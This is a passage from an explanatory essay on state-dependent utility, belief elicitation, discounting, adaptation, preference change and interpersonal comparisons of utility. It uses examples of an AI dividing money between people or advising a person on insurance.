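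Other methods stay closer to real choices but need a lot of data or money. According to Tsakas, one of Karni's earlier proposals assumes that utility in each state has a limit, and its estimate approaches the person's true belief as the prizes grow. Experimenters would therefore have to pay enormous sums or ask about imaginary ones. Jay Lu's 2019 method uses the choices people make after many independent signals about the state, which are hard to collect if the event happens only once, such as an election or one man's recovery.

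Tsakas's own method adds a second uncertain event, called a proxy. Suppose the paralysed man joins a trial where he is equally likely to receive a drug or a placebo. We ask his wife to bet on which he received. Some bets count only if he recovers, and others only if he does not. Each bet can pay out in only one state, so the value of money in that state affects both sides of the bet equally and cancels out.

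Suppose her bets show that she will think there is a 60 per cent chance he had the drug if he recovers, and a 20 per cent chance if he stays paralysed. She knows that the overall chance he had the drug is 50 per cent, so her probability of recovery, *r*, must satisfy 0.6r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.75. The chance that he takes the placebo and recovers is then 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3. Half of all patients take the placebo, so she thinks his chance of recovering without the drug is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent, and his chance of staying paralysed without it is 40 per cent. If she was also indifferent about the insurance policy, money must be worth six times as much to her if he recovers as it is if he stays paralysed.

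The method assumes that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he had. Side effects could make this false, but the assumption is far more plausible than that she doesn't care whether he recovers. The method also requires her to believe that the drug affects his chance of recovery, and to combine probabilities correctly. If there is no trial, we could tell her that a doctor has predicted recovery, but that there is an even chance the doctor is a charlatan.

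Sometimes we only need to know whether a stated belief is too high or too low. Tsakas (2021), in *Identification of misreported beliefs*, tests this by adding a single choice. We first ask a Democrat how likely her candidate is to win, and reward accuracy with a better chance of a fixed prize. Then we let her choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads brings both the prize and a donation to the candidate's campaign, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings the prize and tails brings the donation. If she chooses the first, she values the prize more when her candidate is more likely to win, so her earlier answer was too high.

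### Health and the value of money

*What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) uses reported happiness rather than bets to study how illness changes the marginal utility of spending. Illness could lower it by making travel harder to enjoy, or raise it by making prepared meals or help at home more useful.

Finkelstein and colleagues used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews a representative sample of older Americans. The 2009 version of their paper covered 11,514 people, interviewed about four times each on average. They included only people who were outside the labour force and had health insurance, so that falling ill would not cut their wages or leave them with large medical bills. They measured utility by whether people agreed that "much of the time during the past week I was happy", and health by how many of seven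 chronic conditions, including diabetes, heart disease and arthritis, a doctor had ever diagnosed.

The method compares how much happiness richer and poorer people lose when they become ill. Suppose illness lowers rich people's happiness from 8 to 6 and poor people's from 6 to 5. Being rich then adds 2 points for healthy people but only 1 for ill people, so money adds less happiness when people are ill. If happiness fell by 2 points for both groups, illness would have no effect on marginal utility.

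The study followed the same people over time, so that a cheerful temperament would not be mistaken for an effect of health. For someone with an average income, one more disease lowered the chance of reporting happiness by 1.1 percentage points, and the drop was larger for people with higher incomes. In the 2009 version, a first disease reduced the marginal utility of spending by about 18 per cent. An increase of one standard deviation in a person's number of diseases, or about 0.6 of a disease, reduced it by 11 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2 to 17 per cent. The published version gives a range of 10 to 25 per cent for an increase of one standard deviation.

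The study's main weakness is that it uses a yes-or-no answer about happiness to measure utility. Eighty-seven per cent of answers were yes. The main analysis treats a fall from 95 to 93 per cent in the chance of a yes as the same loss of utility as a fall from 80 to 78. If that is wrong, an equal loss for rich and poor could look unequal. The researchers tried other ways of converting answers into utility and concluded that such errors probably did not explain their result. But *Approaches to Estimating the Health State Dependence of the Utility Function* (2009), by the same researchers, Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, warns that plausible conversions could change the size or even the direction of such estimates.

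The percentages also depend on the assumption that richer people are happier only because they spend more. If some of them are happier for other reasons, the study overestimates how much money adds to healthy people's happiness, and the true percentage decline is larger.

Finkelstein and colleagues review other methods, which have produced very different results. Lee Lillard and Yoram Weiss inferred older people's spending from their incomes and savings, and estimated that marginal utility is 55 per cent higher in illness than in health. Their result depends on their assumptions about how much people want to leave to their heirs. Ryan Edwards also concluded that marginal utility rises in illness, because people who expected uninsured health problems held fewer risky investments. In three other studies, people said how much money would compensate them for hypothetical health risks. One, of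 chemical workers, put marginal utility in illness at 77 to 93 per cent of its level in health. Another, about injuries from household products, found no difference. The third, about multiple sclerosis, put it at only 8 per cent of its level in health.

Some of these differences may be real, since multiple sclerosis and an injury from a cleaning product affect people's lives differently. But the surveys also depend on people predicting how much they would value money in a state of health that many had never experienced. The happiness study avoids that problem, which makes it better evidence on this point. However, its range of 10 to 25 per cent is an average for older, insured Americans with common diseases, so an AI should not apply it to everyone who is ill.

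### One person in two states and two people

Comparing Ana's utility when she is well with her utility when she is ill has the same mathematical form as comparing her utility with Ben's. Her expected utility is p(well) × u_well + p(ill) × u_ill, and the total for the two people is w_Ana × u_Ana + w_Ben × u_Ben, so the probabilities in the first sum act as weights. Doubling u_Ben is equivalent to doubling Ben's weight, and doubling u_ill has the same effect on Ana's choices as doubling the odds she gives to falling ill.

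The proposed remedies are also similar. Baccelli likens Karni and Schmeidler's hypothetical preferences to extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Ana cannot choose between being herself and being Ben, just as Mr Smith cannot choose whether his wife lives. Baccelli also compares Savage's condition that preferences stay the same across events to a rule few people would accept, under which society may prefer something only if every member does.

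We have more evidence for comparing Ana's two states than for comparing Ana with Ben. Medical records are evidence about Ana's probability of falling ill, but no record could establish how much weight Ben deserves. Ana also makes choices that affect her in both states, such as buying insurance, and from these we can at least infer the products of probability and utility. Ana and Ben have no common set of choices from which we could infer the products of weight and utility. If Ana has been both well and ill, she can also compare the two states from memory, though the colonoscopy patients' ratings show how unreliable memory can be.

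These differences make it easier to compare Ana's states than to compare two people, but we still cannot tell from her ordinary choices how much more a euro is worth to her in one state than in another. Anyone who rejects comparisons between people on the grounds that they cannot be inferred from choices should, for the same reason, reject the assumption that money is worth the same to Ana whether she is sick or healthy. Economists routinely make that assumption when they calculate how much insurance people should have.

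### An AI that learns in one state and acts in another

Suppose an AI has watched Ana only while she was well, when she spent money on travel and never bought prepared meals. If she falls ill and the AI keeps booking trips, it has mistaken a preference that depended on her health for a permanent one. It can correct this by watching what she buys while she is ill.

But even complete records of what Ana buys in each state would not tell the AI how to divide her money between them, because if illness halved the value of everything, she would still buy the same things with the same budget. Dividing the money wrongly could still leave her worse off. In the 2009 version of their paper, Finkelstein and colleagues use a simple model to calculate what share of medical costs insurance should cover for someone moderately averse to risk. The share is 82 per cent if illness leaves marginal utility unchanged,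 73 per cent if illness lowers it by a tenth, and 91 per cent if illness raises it by a tenth.

The AI can also misread why Ana has no insurance. She may underestimate her risk, or she may expect to have little use for money when ill. Telling her the true odds would help only in the first case. If the AI assumes that money is worth the same to her whether she is ill or well, it will conclude that she underestimates her risk and may persuade her to buy cover she does not need.

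A change in marginal utility affects how the AI divides money between people. Suppose Ana has one chronic disease and Ben has none, but their utilities are otherwise the same. Suppose also that each person's utility rises with the logarithm of what they spend, as the happiness study assumes. If the disease lowers Ana's marginal utility by 18 per cent, an AI with €100 to share will give her about €45 and Ben €55. If Lillard and Weiss's estimate applies to her instead, she should get about €61. Neither figure applies to medical care, because both studies measured the value of other spending. A euro spent on effective treatment may do much more for Ana than for Ben, even if a euro spent on travel does less.

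## When a person's preferences change over time

Ana chooses how to divide her money between being well and being ill when she buys insurance, and between this year and later ones when she saves. She has to decide now how much to save, and in ten years she may think she got it wrong, even if her values haven't changed. She may discount the future, giving a benefit less weight because it is further away. She may discount inconsistently, so that her preference between two future dates changes merely because they have come closer. Or she may adapt, so that a new house or a bad knee affects her happiness less after a few years than it did at first. Her values may also change, as they might for an artist who becomes a banker and no longer sees the point of painting.

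Discounting changes the weight Ana puts on each term in the sum over *t*, while adaptation changes the terms themselves. If her values change, we also have to decide whether to use her earlier or later values to judge how good each outcome is for her.

### Discounting and broken plans

Economists usually assume that people discount at a constant rate. Each year of delay multiplies the weight of a benefit by δ, a number a little below 1, so the value today of a series of yearly utilities is

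U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

This is exponential discounting. If δ is 0.95, utility ten years away counts for about 60 per cent as much as utility now.

People who discount in this way keep to their plans unless something unexpected happens. Robert Strotz (1956) proved in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* that no other pattern guarantees this if the discount depends on how far away a date is. In 1956, such a person gives the years 1957 and 1958 weights of δ and δ², and in 1957 gives them weights of 1 and δ. The ratio is the same, so the best way to divide money between the two years does not change. With any other pattern, some of these ratios change as time passes.

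David Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, used a formula in which everything that is not immediate loses an extra share of its weight:

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here β is between 0 and 1. Laibson called this quasi-hyperbolic discounting because it imitates the hyperbola-like curves psychologists had found in the choices of animals and people. To show the effect, Laibson asks in *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (2010) whether you would prefer a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute one in an hour, and then asks the same question about massages a week from now. Suppose Ana's enjoyment is proportional to the length of the massage, her β is 0.7, and δ is close enough to 1 over a week to ignore.

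| When the shorter massage would start | Value of 15 minutes | Value of 20 minutes, an hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 15 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |
| In a week | 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 | 0.7 × 20 = 14 |

Ana books the longer massage for next week. If she can change her mind on the day, she will take the shorter one, although she enjoys massages just as much as before.

*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* combines 86 studies and estimates β at 0.94 for money (95 per cent confidence interval 0.91 to 0.97) and 0.75 for other rewards (0.64 to 0.86). Money may be a poor test, since people need not spend it on the day they receive it. With β at 0.75, someone choosing between the two massages today would value them equally. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, also found that people favour the present on average, but the 220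 estimates they examined varied a great deal between studies.

People who expect their preferences to change can commit themselves in advance. Strotz had his university pay his salary over twelve months, although he could have earned interest by taking it over nine. People who cannot commit themselves can instead choose the best plan among those they will follow. Laibson points out that in 1994 over two-thirds of American households' domestic assets were things that are hard to turn into cash quickly, such as pensions and houses. He suggests that making money easier to reach may leave people worse off by removing a limit on their own later spending.

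Whether they are worse off depends on which preferences we use to judge. Strotz concluded that it makes no sense to defer to "the consumer" here, because "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and the familiar problems of comparing people's utilities return. He still proposed, as a practical rule, that we trust people to divide their resources among future dates as long as none of those dates is close. This would favour the massage Ana booked a week ahead. The rule is sensible if the pull of an immediate pleasure distorts her judgement. But someone who thinks that wanting a thing now is as good a reason as any other will not see why Ana's earlier preference should prevail.

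### How far people adapt

The best-known evidence on adaptation comes from *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims: Is Happiness Relative?* (1978), for which the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman interviewed 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents, and a comparison group of 22 people who had experienced neither. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0 on average, the comparison group at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0. The winners also reported less pleasure than the comparison group from everyday activities, such as talking with a friend.

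The accident victims in this study were clearly less happy than the comparison group, although people often retell the study as evidence that neither winning the lottery nor paralysis makes much difference in the end. The groups were small, so a difference as small as the one between the winners and the comparison group could easily be due to chance. The researchers also interviewed each person only once, so they could not observe anyone adapting.

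Later studies followed the same people for years. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), the psychologist Richard Lucas used German and British survey data on 951 people from before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.3 standard deviations, depending on the sample and the severity of the disability, and recovered little over the following years. An earlier study by Lucas and three colleagues, *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction* (2004), followed more than 24,000 Germans for 15 years. People who lost their jobs became less satisfied and, on average, only partly recovered, even after finding new work.

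People can fail to foresee adaptation even when it is only partial. In *(Mis-)Predicted Subjective Well-Being Following Life Events*, Stutzer and Odermatt (2017) compared the life satisfaction that people forecast soon after a major event with what they reported five years later. The forecasts were systematically wrong, and unforeseen adaptation seems to explain at least part of the error after widowhood, unemployment, disability and marriage. In a press release about the study, *Happiness research* (2019), the University of Basel adds that people adapt more easily to material goods than to social circumstances. Someone who moves to a bigger house far from their friends may therefore get used to the house but keep missing their friends.

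### Predicting one's own tastes

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, argue that such mistakes follow a pattern. People usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much. If *s* is the condition a person will be in, such as hungry or used to dialysis, and *s′* is the condition they are in now, their prediction of the utility of *c* is

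ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α)u(c, s) + αu(c, s′)

When α is 0, they predict correctly. When α is 1, they assume that their tastes will stay as they are.

In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, office workers chose a snack for the following week. They chose either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, and the snack would arrive at one of those two times.

| When choosing | Chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be hungry | Chose an unhealthy snack for a time when they would be full |
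|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

People who were hungry and expected to be full allowed for some of the change, since they chose an unhealthy snack less often than those who expected to be hungry. But 42 per cent of them still chose one, compared with 26 per cent of people who were full both times. If we treat these percentages as a rough measure of taste, α is (42 − 26)/(78 − 26), or about 0.3. For people who were full and expected to be hungry, it is about 0.4. Everybody has often been hungry, so inexperience cannot explain the mistake.

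The same pattern appears over longer periods. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, healthy people predicted that life on dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Patients might be using the scale differently, but Loewenstein and colleagues report that more precise scales widened such gaps. Another study asked people waiting for a kidney transplant to predict their quality of life a year later. Those who received a kidney overestimated it, and those who did not underestimated it. Noise may be an exception, because people expect to get used to it but often become more irritated.

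Projection bias can lead people to abandon their plans even when they discount at a constant rate. A stressed student may start smoking and intend to stop after graduating, without realising how strong the craving will be by then. If we saw only that the student planned to stop and did not, we could not tell whether the cause was a low β (present bias) or a high α (projection bias). Restricting the student's later choices would help in either case. Better information about addiction would help much more if the student had mispredicted the craving.

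Kahneman and Sugden (2005) explore whether economists should value public projects by the happiness people experience, partly because people forecast their own happiness unreliably. Using patients' own ratings of life on dialysis would avoid the errors healthy people make in forecasting it, but would also lower the value of a cure. Replacing a year of dialysis with a year of perfect health is worth 0.61 on healthy people's ratings and only 0.44 on patients' ratings. The better patients cope with dialysis, the less a cure is worth by this measure.

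### Adding up moments

Kahneman and colleagues would avoid choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences by adding up how the person feels at each moment. This sum treats no particular date as "now", so it doesn't favour one time over another. If each minute of a massage feels equally good, twenty minutes are better than fifteen, whenever they happen.

They derive the sum from three rules. Adding a stretch of time that feels neither good nor bad leaves the value of an episode unchanged. Making any moment feel better never makes the episode worse. And replacing one part of an episode with a better part improves the whole. If all three hold, there is a function *v* that is zero at the neutral point, never falls as happiness rises, and ranks episodes by

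Total utility = ∫ v(h(t)) dt

where h(t) is happiness at time *t*. The function is needed because a reading of 8 may not be twice as good as a reading of 4. It also gives length an exact role. An afternoon with one hour of pleasure and three hours of discomfort is good overall only if, after we apply *v*, the pleasure is on average more than three times as intense as the discomfort.

The rule about replacing parts would be implausible if it applied to activities. After a morning at a computer, a strenuous walk may be better than an afternoon with a book, but after a morning of tennis it may be worse. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the rule applies to feelings. If the tennis makes the walk less pleasant, the readings taken during the walk will already be lower.

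They also have to assume that a reading means the same thing at every moment, and they concede that this probably fails when we compare someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult. In the colonoscopy study, doctors' and patients' ratings of the patient's overall discomfort had a correlation of 0.67, which suggests that people share a rough scale for that kind of pain. But we can infer little from this about whether a "7" at twenty feels like a "7" at sixty. Ana cannot have both feelings at once, and she remembers the earlier one imperfectly, so comparing distant parts of her life requires an assumption much like the one we need to compare her with Ben.

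Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only where a separate value judgement has established that felt happiness is the right standard. An artist deciding whether to become a banker may reject that standard, so even a perfect record of feelings would not settle every case.

### Which self counts

If we use preferences instead, we have to decide whether to count a person's past, present or future preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit considers someone who, when he was young, wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later stopped wanting it. Now that he is older and has no wish to write poems, it is hard to believe that the old desire gives him a reason to start. Richard Brandt gives a simpler example of a boy who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday but has lost all interest by the time he is fifty.

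If only present preferences count, as these cases suggest, Ana could ignore preferences she is sure to have later, and neglect her pension because she does not yet care about being comfortable at eighty. If future preferences do count, we need to explain why past ones do not. One explanation is that Ana will be there to benefit when she is eighty, whereas the boy who wanted the roller coaster is no longer there to enjoy it. This works well for comfort and birthday treats but is less convincing for commitments, since someone who gave years to a cause may feel that dropping it would betray the past self who made those sacrifices.

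Some choices affect what a person will later prefer. The philosopher L. A. Paul's main example in *Transformative Experience* (2014) is having a first child. Paul argues that people cannot know what being a parent will be like for them until they are one, and that becoming a parent may change what they care about most. Someone deciding whether to have a child could ask parents whether they are glad they did, but parents who say yes are judging by preferences that the person asking does not have and may not want.

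In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that Ana should rank her options by a weighted sum of the utilities that her past, present and future selves assign to them. Pettigrew gives past selves some weight partly because the present self may benefit from sacrifices they made. To keep the example simple, suppose Ana considers only her present self and the future self that each option would produce.

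| Option | Present self | Future self | Equal weights (0.5 and 0.5) | More weight on the present (0.7 and 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have a child | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Have no child | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

With equal weights, Ana should have a child, but with more weight on the present, she should not. The method makes her decision explicit but cannot supply the weights, and Pettigrew does not think one set is right for everybody.

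The weighted sum also needs every self's utility to be on the same scale. If we had put the future parent's utility at 7 instead of 9, equal weights would have favoured having no child, 6 to 5.5. We met the same difficulty when we doubled Ben's scale. Scales may be easier to match within one life, because Ana at thirty and Ana at thirty-one will share most of their preferences and memories. We could use the preferences they share to match their scales, and then match thirty-one with thirty-two in the same way. But small errors can build up over forty years, and an experience that changes someone suddenly may leave few shared preferences to use.

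### Learning to want less

People sometimes change their preferences because they cannot get what they want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster uses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. If we go by the fox's new preferences, he loses nothing by being unable to reach the grapes. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. He distinguishes them from the preferences of someone who deliberately learns to want only what is possible, as the Stoics recommended, because the fox doesn't notice his change of mind.

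Amartya Sen thinks the problem is widespread among people who have been poor or oppressed all their lives. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5 per cent said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. An adviser who relied on these answers would have sent help to the men. But women in that society were generally more deprived than men, so the widows are very unlikely to have been that much healthier. Sen thinks they reported less illness because they had learned to expect little.

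The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their conditions, they do not seem to have been angry about them or thought them wrong. Afterwards, they demanded clean water and electricity. Nussbaum concludes that we should judge people's lives by what they can do and be, including being healthy and well fed, rather than by how satisfied they are.

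How damaging these cases are depends on what utility means. A defender of felt happiness can say that hunger and illness are painful even for people who do not complain, so the widows' answers were a poor measure of how they felt. This is plausible for the malnourished and the ill, but less so for someone who has truly become content with a narrow life. In that case, the defender has to accept that the person has lost little happiness, and the critic has to argue that something besides happiness is missing.

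A defender of preferences can count only what people would want if they were well informed and had real alternatives. The example of the women in Andhra Pradesh supports this reply, since their demands changed once they saw what was possible. But we cannot dismiss every preference that hardship has shaped. Someone who comes to love wheelchair basketball after an accident has also adapted to what is available, and so have dialysis patients who rate their lives higher than outsiders would. Their judgements deserve more trust than those of people who have known only deprivation, because they know what their lives are like and usually remember the alternative.

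### Paul the artist and Paul the banker

The philosopher Richard Arneson has proposed that, for questions of justice, we compare people's welfare by how well their lives satisfy the preferences they would have for themselves after thinking clearly, calmly and with full information. Each person's own ideals would determine what a good life is, so the state would not have to decide. Alex Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that the proposal fails even when nobody has been deprived, deceived or coerced.

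Voorhoeve distinguishes limited preferences, which rank situations while a person's tastes and values stay fixed, from extended preferences, which also rank the tastes and values themselves. For example, two people may enjoy the same food, though only one would rather lose that taste and come to love music. Voorhoeve argues that a measure of welfare should use extended preferences because people care which things they value. Being committed to art, for example, includes wanting to go on appreciating it.

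Voorhoeve then imagines Paul, a struggling artist who could become a successful banker with a banker's values. Voorhoeve scores each possible life from 0 for the worst, in Paul's view, to 1 for the best, using gambles to place the lives in between. As an artist, Paul scores his present life at 0.8 and life as a successful banker at 0.3. But if he became that banker, he would score his new life at 1.

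If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have while living it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1. We would then have to say that what would turn him into a banker is worth more to him than what helps him keep his love of art, even though he now firmly rejects becoming a banker. If we judge both lives by his present preferences, becoming a banker lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But if he became a banker anyway and was later offered a way back, we would have to call going back an improvement, even though Paul the banker would think it a disaster.

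Averaging the two sets of preferences over time also gives odd results. Suppose Paul was an artist for 30 years and has been a banker for 10. His preferences as an artist would get three-quarters of the weight, so evening classes in art appreciation could count as improving his welfare even if he now saw no value in them.

The problem arises only when extended preferences change. Voorhoeve contrasts this with the case of someone who cares only about pleasure and switches from liking fish to liking steak. Before and after the switch, this person ranks every combination of meal and taste by how much pleasure it gives, so both selves agree on which would be best. Some economists have thought that everyone must have the same extended preferences, which would remove the problem and also provide a basis for comparing people. Broome (1993) argues in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*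 that they reached this conclusion by mistakenly treating what causes someone's preferences as one of the things those preferences are about. Paul's upbringing may explain why he loves art, but it does not follow that everyone who took his upbringing into account would rank his possible lives as he does.

Arneson could reply that ideal deliberation would lead the two Pauls to the same preferences, since each would know what both lives were like. This may sometimes happen, but full information does not guarantee it. Two people can know everything about painting and banking and still disagree about which is worth devoting a life to, and one person with the same knowledge can judge differently at thirty and at fifty.

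He could also question the scores. Becoming a banker counts as an improvement only because Voorhoeve sets the best life at 1 for both the artist and the banker. If the banker's best life scored 0.7 on the artist's scale, staying an artist would be better by the first method too. This weakens the example, but neither Paul's preferences as an artist nor his preferences as a banker give us a reason to choose 0.7. With some other pair of lives, any fixed way of matching the scales could still favour a change that the person now rejects.

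Arneson's most promising reply is to compare his measure with Voorhoeve's alternative. Voorhoeve suggests judging everyone's welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, leisure, time with family and friends, success in one's main endeavours, and the means to develop the values one wants to have. He grants that such a list does not fully respect each person's view of their own good, but argues that no measure based on preferences can either. This makes the two approaches equal in this respect only if they fall short by the same amount. A measure based on preferences goes wrong when people's deepest values change. A list with the same weights for everybody can misjudge even someone whose values never change, such as an artist who would give up health and leisure for painting.

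The strength of this reply depends partly on how often people change as deeply as Paul does. If few do, Arneson's measure will reflect most people's views of their own lives better than the list does. For those who do change, the list has the advantage that losing the freedom to remain an artist can count as bad for Paul even if he later stops minding.

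## The case against comparing one person's utility with another's

Matching the utility scales of Paul the artist and Paul the banker was hard, even though they are the same man. Many economists have held that Ana's scale can't be matched with Ben's even in principle, because there is no fact about whether Ana would gain more from something than Ben would. If they are right, an AI that adds up people's utilities cannot discover how to weigh one person's against another's, however much it learns about them.

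Their argument has three premises:

1. The only evidence about how much utility a person gets is what other people can observe, chiefly the person's choices.
2. Multiplying all of that person's utilities by the same positive number leaves this evidence unchanged.
3. A statement that no evidence could settle is either meaningless or a value judgement.

### Jevons, Robbins and Arrow

The economist William Stanley Jevons supplied the first two premises in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871). He doubted that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, and found it hard even to conceive of a unit of pleasure. He proposed instead to measure feelings by their effect on decisions, as we measure gravity by its effect on a pendulum. "The will is our pendulum", he wrote, and market price lists record its swings. From these records we can compare Ana's pleasures with each other, but not with Ben's.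 One mind might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another, and we "should never be able to discover the difference".

Jevons thought economics could do without comparing one person's utility with another's, because each buyer weighs only their own motives. But he also accepted the utilitarian view that actions are right or wrong according to their effect on human happiness. Judging a policy that way when it helps some people and harms others requires comparing their utilities, which he saw no way to do.

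Lionel Robbins, of the London School of Economics, used the argument against a popular case for redistribution. The more money people have, the less they value an extra pound. Many English economists inferred that moving money from the rich to the poor raises total utility, provided it does not much affect production. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) objected that this conclusion compares different people's satisfaction, while the premise is only about how each person values their own money. We can check whether A prefers one thing to another by asking A or watching what A does. But if we disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, testing their blood would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and asking them would not help because each may claim to get more.

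Robbins then imagined a visitor from another civilisation who claims that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower caste. We could call the claim hateful, but we could not refute it or prove that people have equal capacities for satisfaction. People in Western democracies assume equality because it is convenient or because they think it right.

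Robbins wanted economists to keep assuming that people have an equal capacity for satisfaction, but to admit that the assumption came from outside their science and that its justification was "more ethical than scientific". Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes* quotes an article he published in 1938 to correct the view, often held, that he banned comparisons of utility between people. In that article he called himself a provisional utilitarian and said that political calculations which do not treat people as equal are, in most cases, "morally revolting".

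Kenneth Arrow went further in 1951, writing that the comparison of different people's utilities "has no meaning" (quoted in Christian List, *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, 2002). This fitted the view of the logical positivists of the 1920s, who held that only statements we can verify by observation, perhaps with some deduction, are meaningful (*Individual and Social Welfare*, 2022). The economist Paul Samuelson applied a similar rule to consumer theory in 1947, when he wrote that every assumption either restricts the data or "is meaningless".

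The scepticism changed how economists worked. According to Scarantino's *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, reviewers in the 1930s mostly disliked Robbins's book, but in 1939 two economists from his circle, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, launched a "New Welfare Economics" that avoided comparing utility between people.

### Faces, words and brain scans

The premise that choices are our main evidence is too narrow. Robbins himself would settle a dispute about A's preferences by asking A. In daily life we also judge from people's faces, voices and gestures, and in a laboratory we could measure heart rate or brain activity.

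Jevons compared the will to a pendulum. Physicists can compare gravity in two places by carrying the same pendulum from one to the other, but nobody can move Ana's will, or her smile, into Ben's mind to see how it responds there. To compare Ana's feelings with Ben's, we therefore need some reason to think that their wills or smiles respond to feelings in the same way.

List works out what such a reason would add. He imagines that we have a reading, perhaps from a face, a heartbeat or a brain scan, that is taken in the same way for everybody and always agrees with the person's own preferences. This is far better evidence than anyone is likely to get. The conclusions we can draw from it depend on what the reading tracks and on what we assume about the people being measured.

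| What the reading tracks | What we assume about everyone | What we can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| How well off the person is | Equal readings mean equal levels | Who is better off |
| How much a change improves things | Equal readings mean equal gains | Who gains more |
| Whether things are good, neutral or bad | Equal readings mean the same side of zero | Who is above or below zero |

An AI that maximises a total needs the kind of reading in the second row. Suppose a window seat produces the same reading in Ana as an opera ticket does in Ben. If equal readings mean equal gains, Ana gains as much from the seat as Ben does from the ticket. If Ana's choices between gambles also show that an opera ticket is worth three window seats to her, the ticket would do three times as much for her as for Ben.

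But a sceptic can reject the assumption that feeling produces readings in the same way in different people. Perhaps Ben feels everything ten times as strongly as we thought, and his brain produces a tenth of the reading for each unit of feeling. Our observations would be the same. So better evidence overturns the premise about rescaling only if we also make that assumption.

This assumption is a strong one for brain scans. The most common method, functional magnetic resonance imaging, detects changes in blood oxygen, so Robbins's remark about blood applies to it directly. The size of the signal depends on a person's blood vessels as well as on the activity of their brain cells, so a larger signal in Ana doesn't necessarily mean that her brain is more active. Even if researchers corrected for differences in blood flow and knew whose brain cells were more active, they would still have to assume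 that equal activity means equal pleasure.

List describes three attitudes to that assumption. Realists think it is true, perhaps because feelings are brain states or always accompany them. Pragmatists treat it as good scientific method. Harsanyi took this view in 1955, arguing that if two people behave alike in every relevant way, a hidden difference between them is a "completely gratuitous hypothesis". Sceptics reply that we have no scientific reason to assume either difference or sameness.

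Harsanyi's argument is persuasive for people who are alike. If Ana and her identical twin make the same choices, laugh at the same jokes and wince at the same injections, supposing that one of them feels a thousand times more than the other adds a complication that explains nothing. The argument is weaker for Ana and Ben, who have different tastes and facial expressions. Ben may smile less because he enjoys things less, or because he comes from a family who seldom smile.

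### How much rescaling is believable

Even if many scales fit the evidence, they need not be equally likely. People's nervous systems work in much the same way, so it would be surprising if one healthy person were a thousand times more sensitive than another.

Jevons's example also requires Ben to feel everything, from toothache to music, less strongly than Ana by the same proportion. The causes we know of rarely affect all feelings equally. Nerve damage dulls pain but not the enjoyment of music. Depression can dull most pleasures, but it also changes how people sleep, move and speak.

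If two people differ in how strongly they feel some things but not others, the difference shows in their choices, and biology can help us interpret those choices. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally rich. Ana would accept a painful injection for €40, and Ben would accept it for €20. Ben may feel half as much pain, or he may get twice as much out of money. If doctors then find that Ben has nerve damage, the first explanation becomes much more credible. This is evidence about the relative strength of two people's feelings, although it still assumes that people with similar bodies feel things in broadly similar ways.

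Evidence of this kind may narrow the range of possible ratios between Ana's unit and Ben's, but it will not give an exact ratio. *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) builds a mathematical model on this idea. The model ranks some pairs of mental and physical states and leaves others unranked. It covers comparisons between people and comparisons of one person at different times, as that person changes.

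An approximate comparison is often enough to act on. In the earlier choice between option x, which gave Ana 10, and option y, which gave Ben 6, y became the better option only if we multiplied Ben's scale by more than 1.67. If our evidence puts the right multiplier between 0.7 and 1.4, the AI should choose x. If the range is 0.5 to 2, the evidence does not show which option is better. If y would save Ben from an injury worth 600 on his present scale, x would be better only if Ben felt everything less than a sixtieth as strongly as we had supposed.

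A sceptic can correctly object that even a wide range assumes what we set out to prove, that one person's utility can be compared with another's. But that assumption is hard to reject, because the sceptic must then hold that nothing we know about bodies makes it more likely that a man with a crushed leg is suffering more than someone with a paper cut.

### Must a fact be testable?

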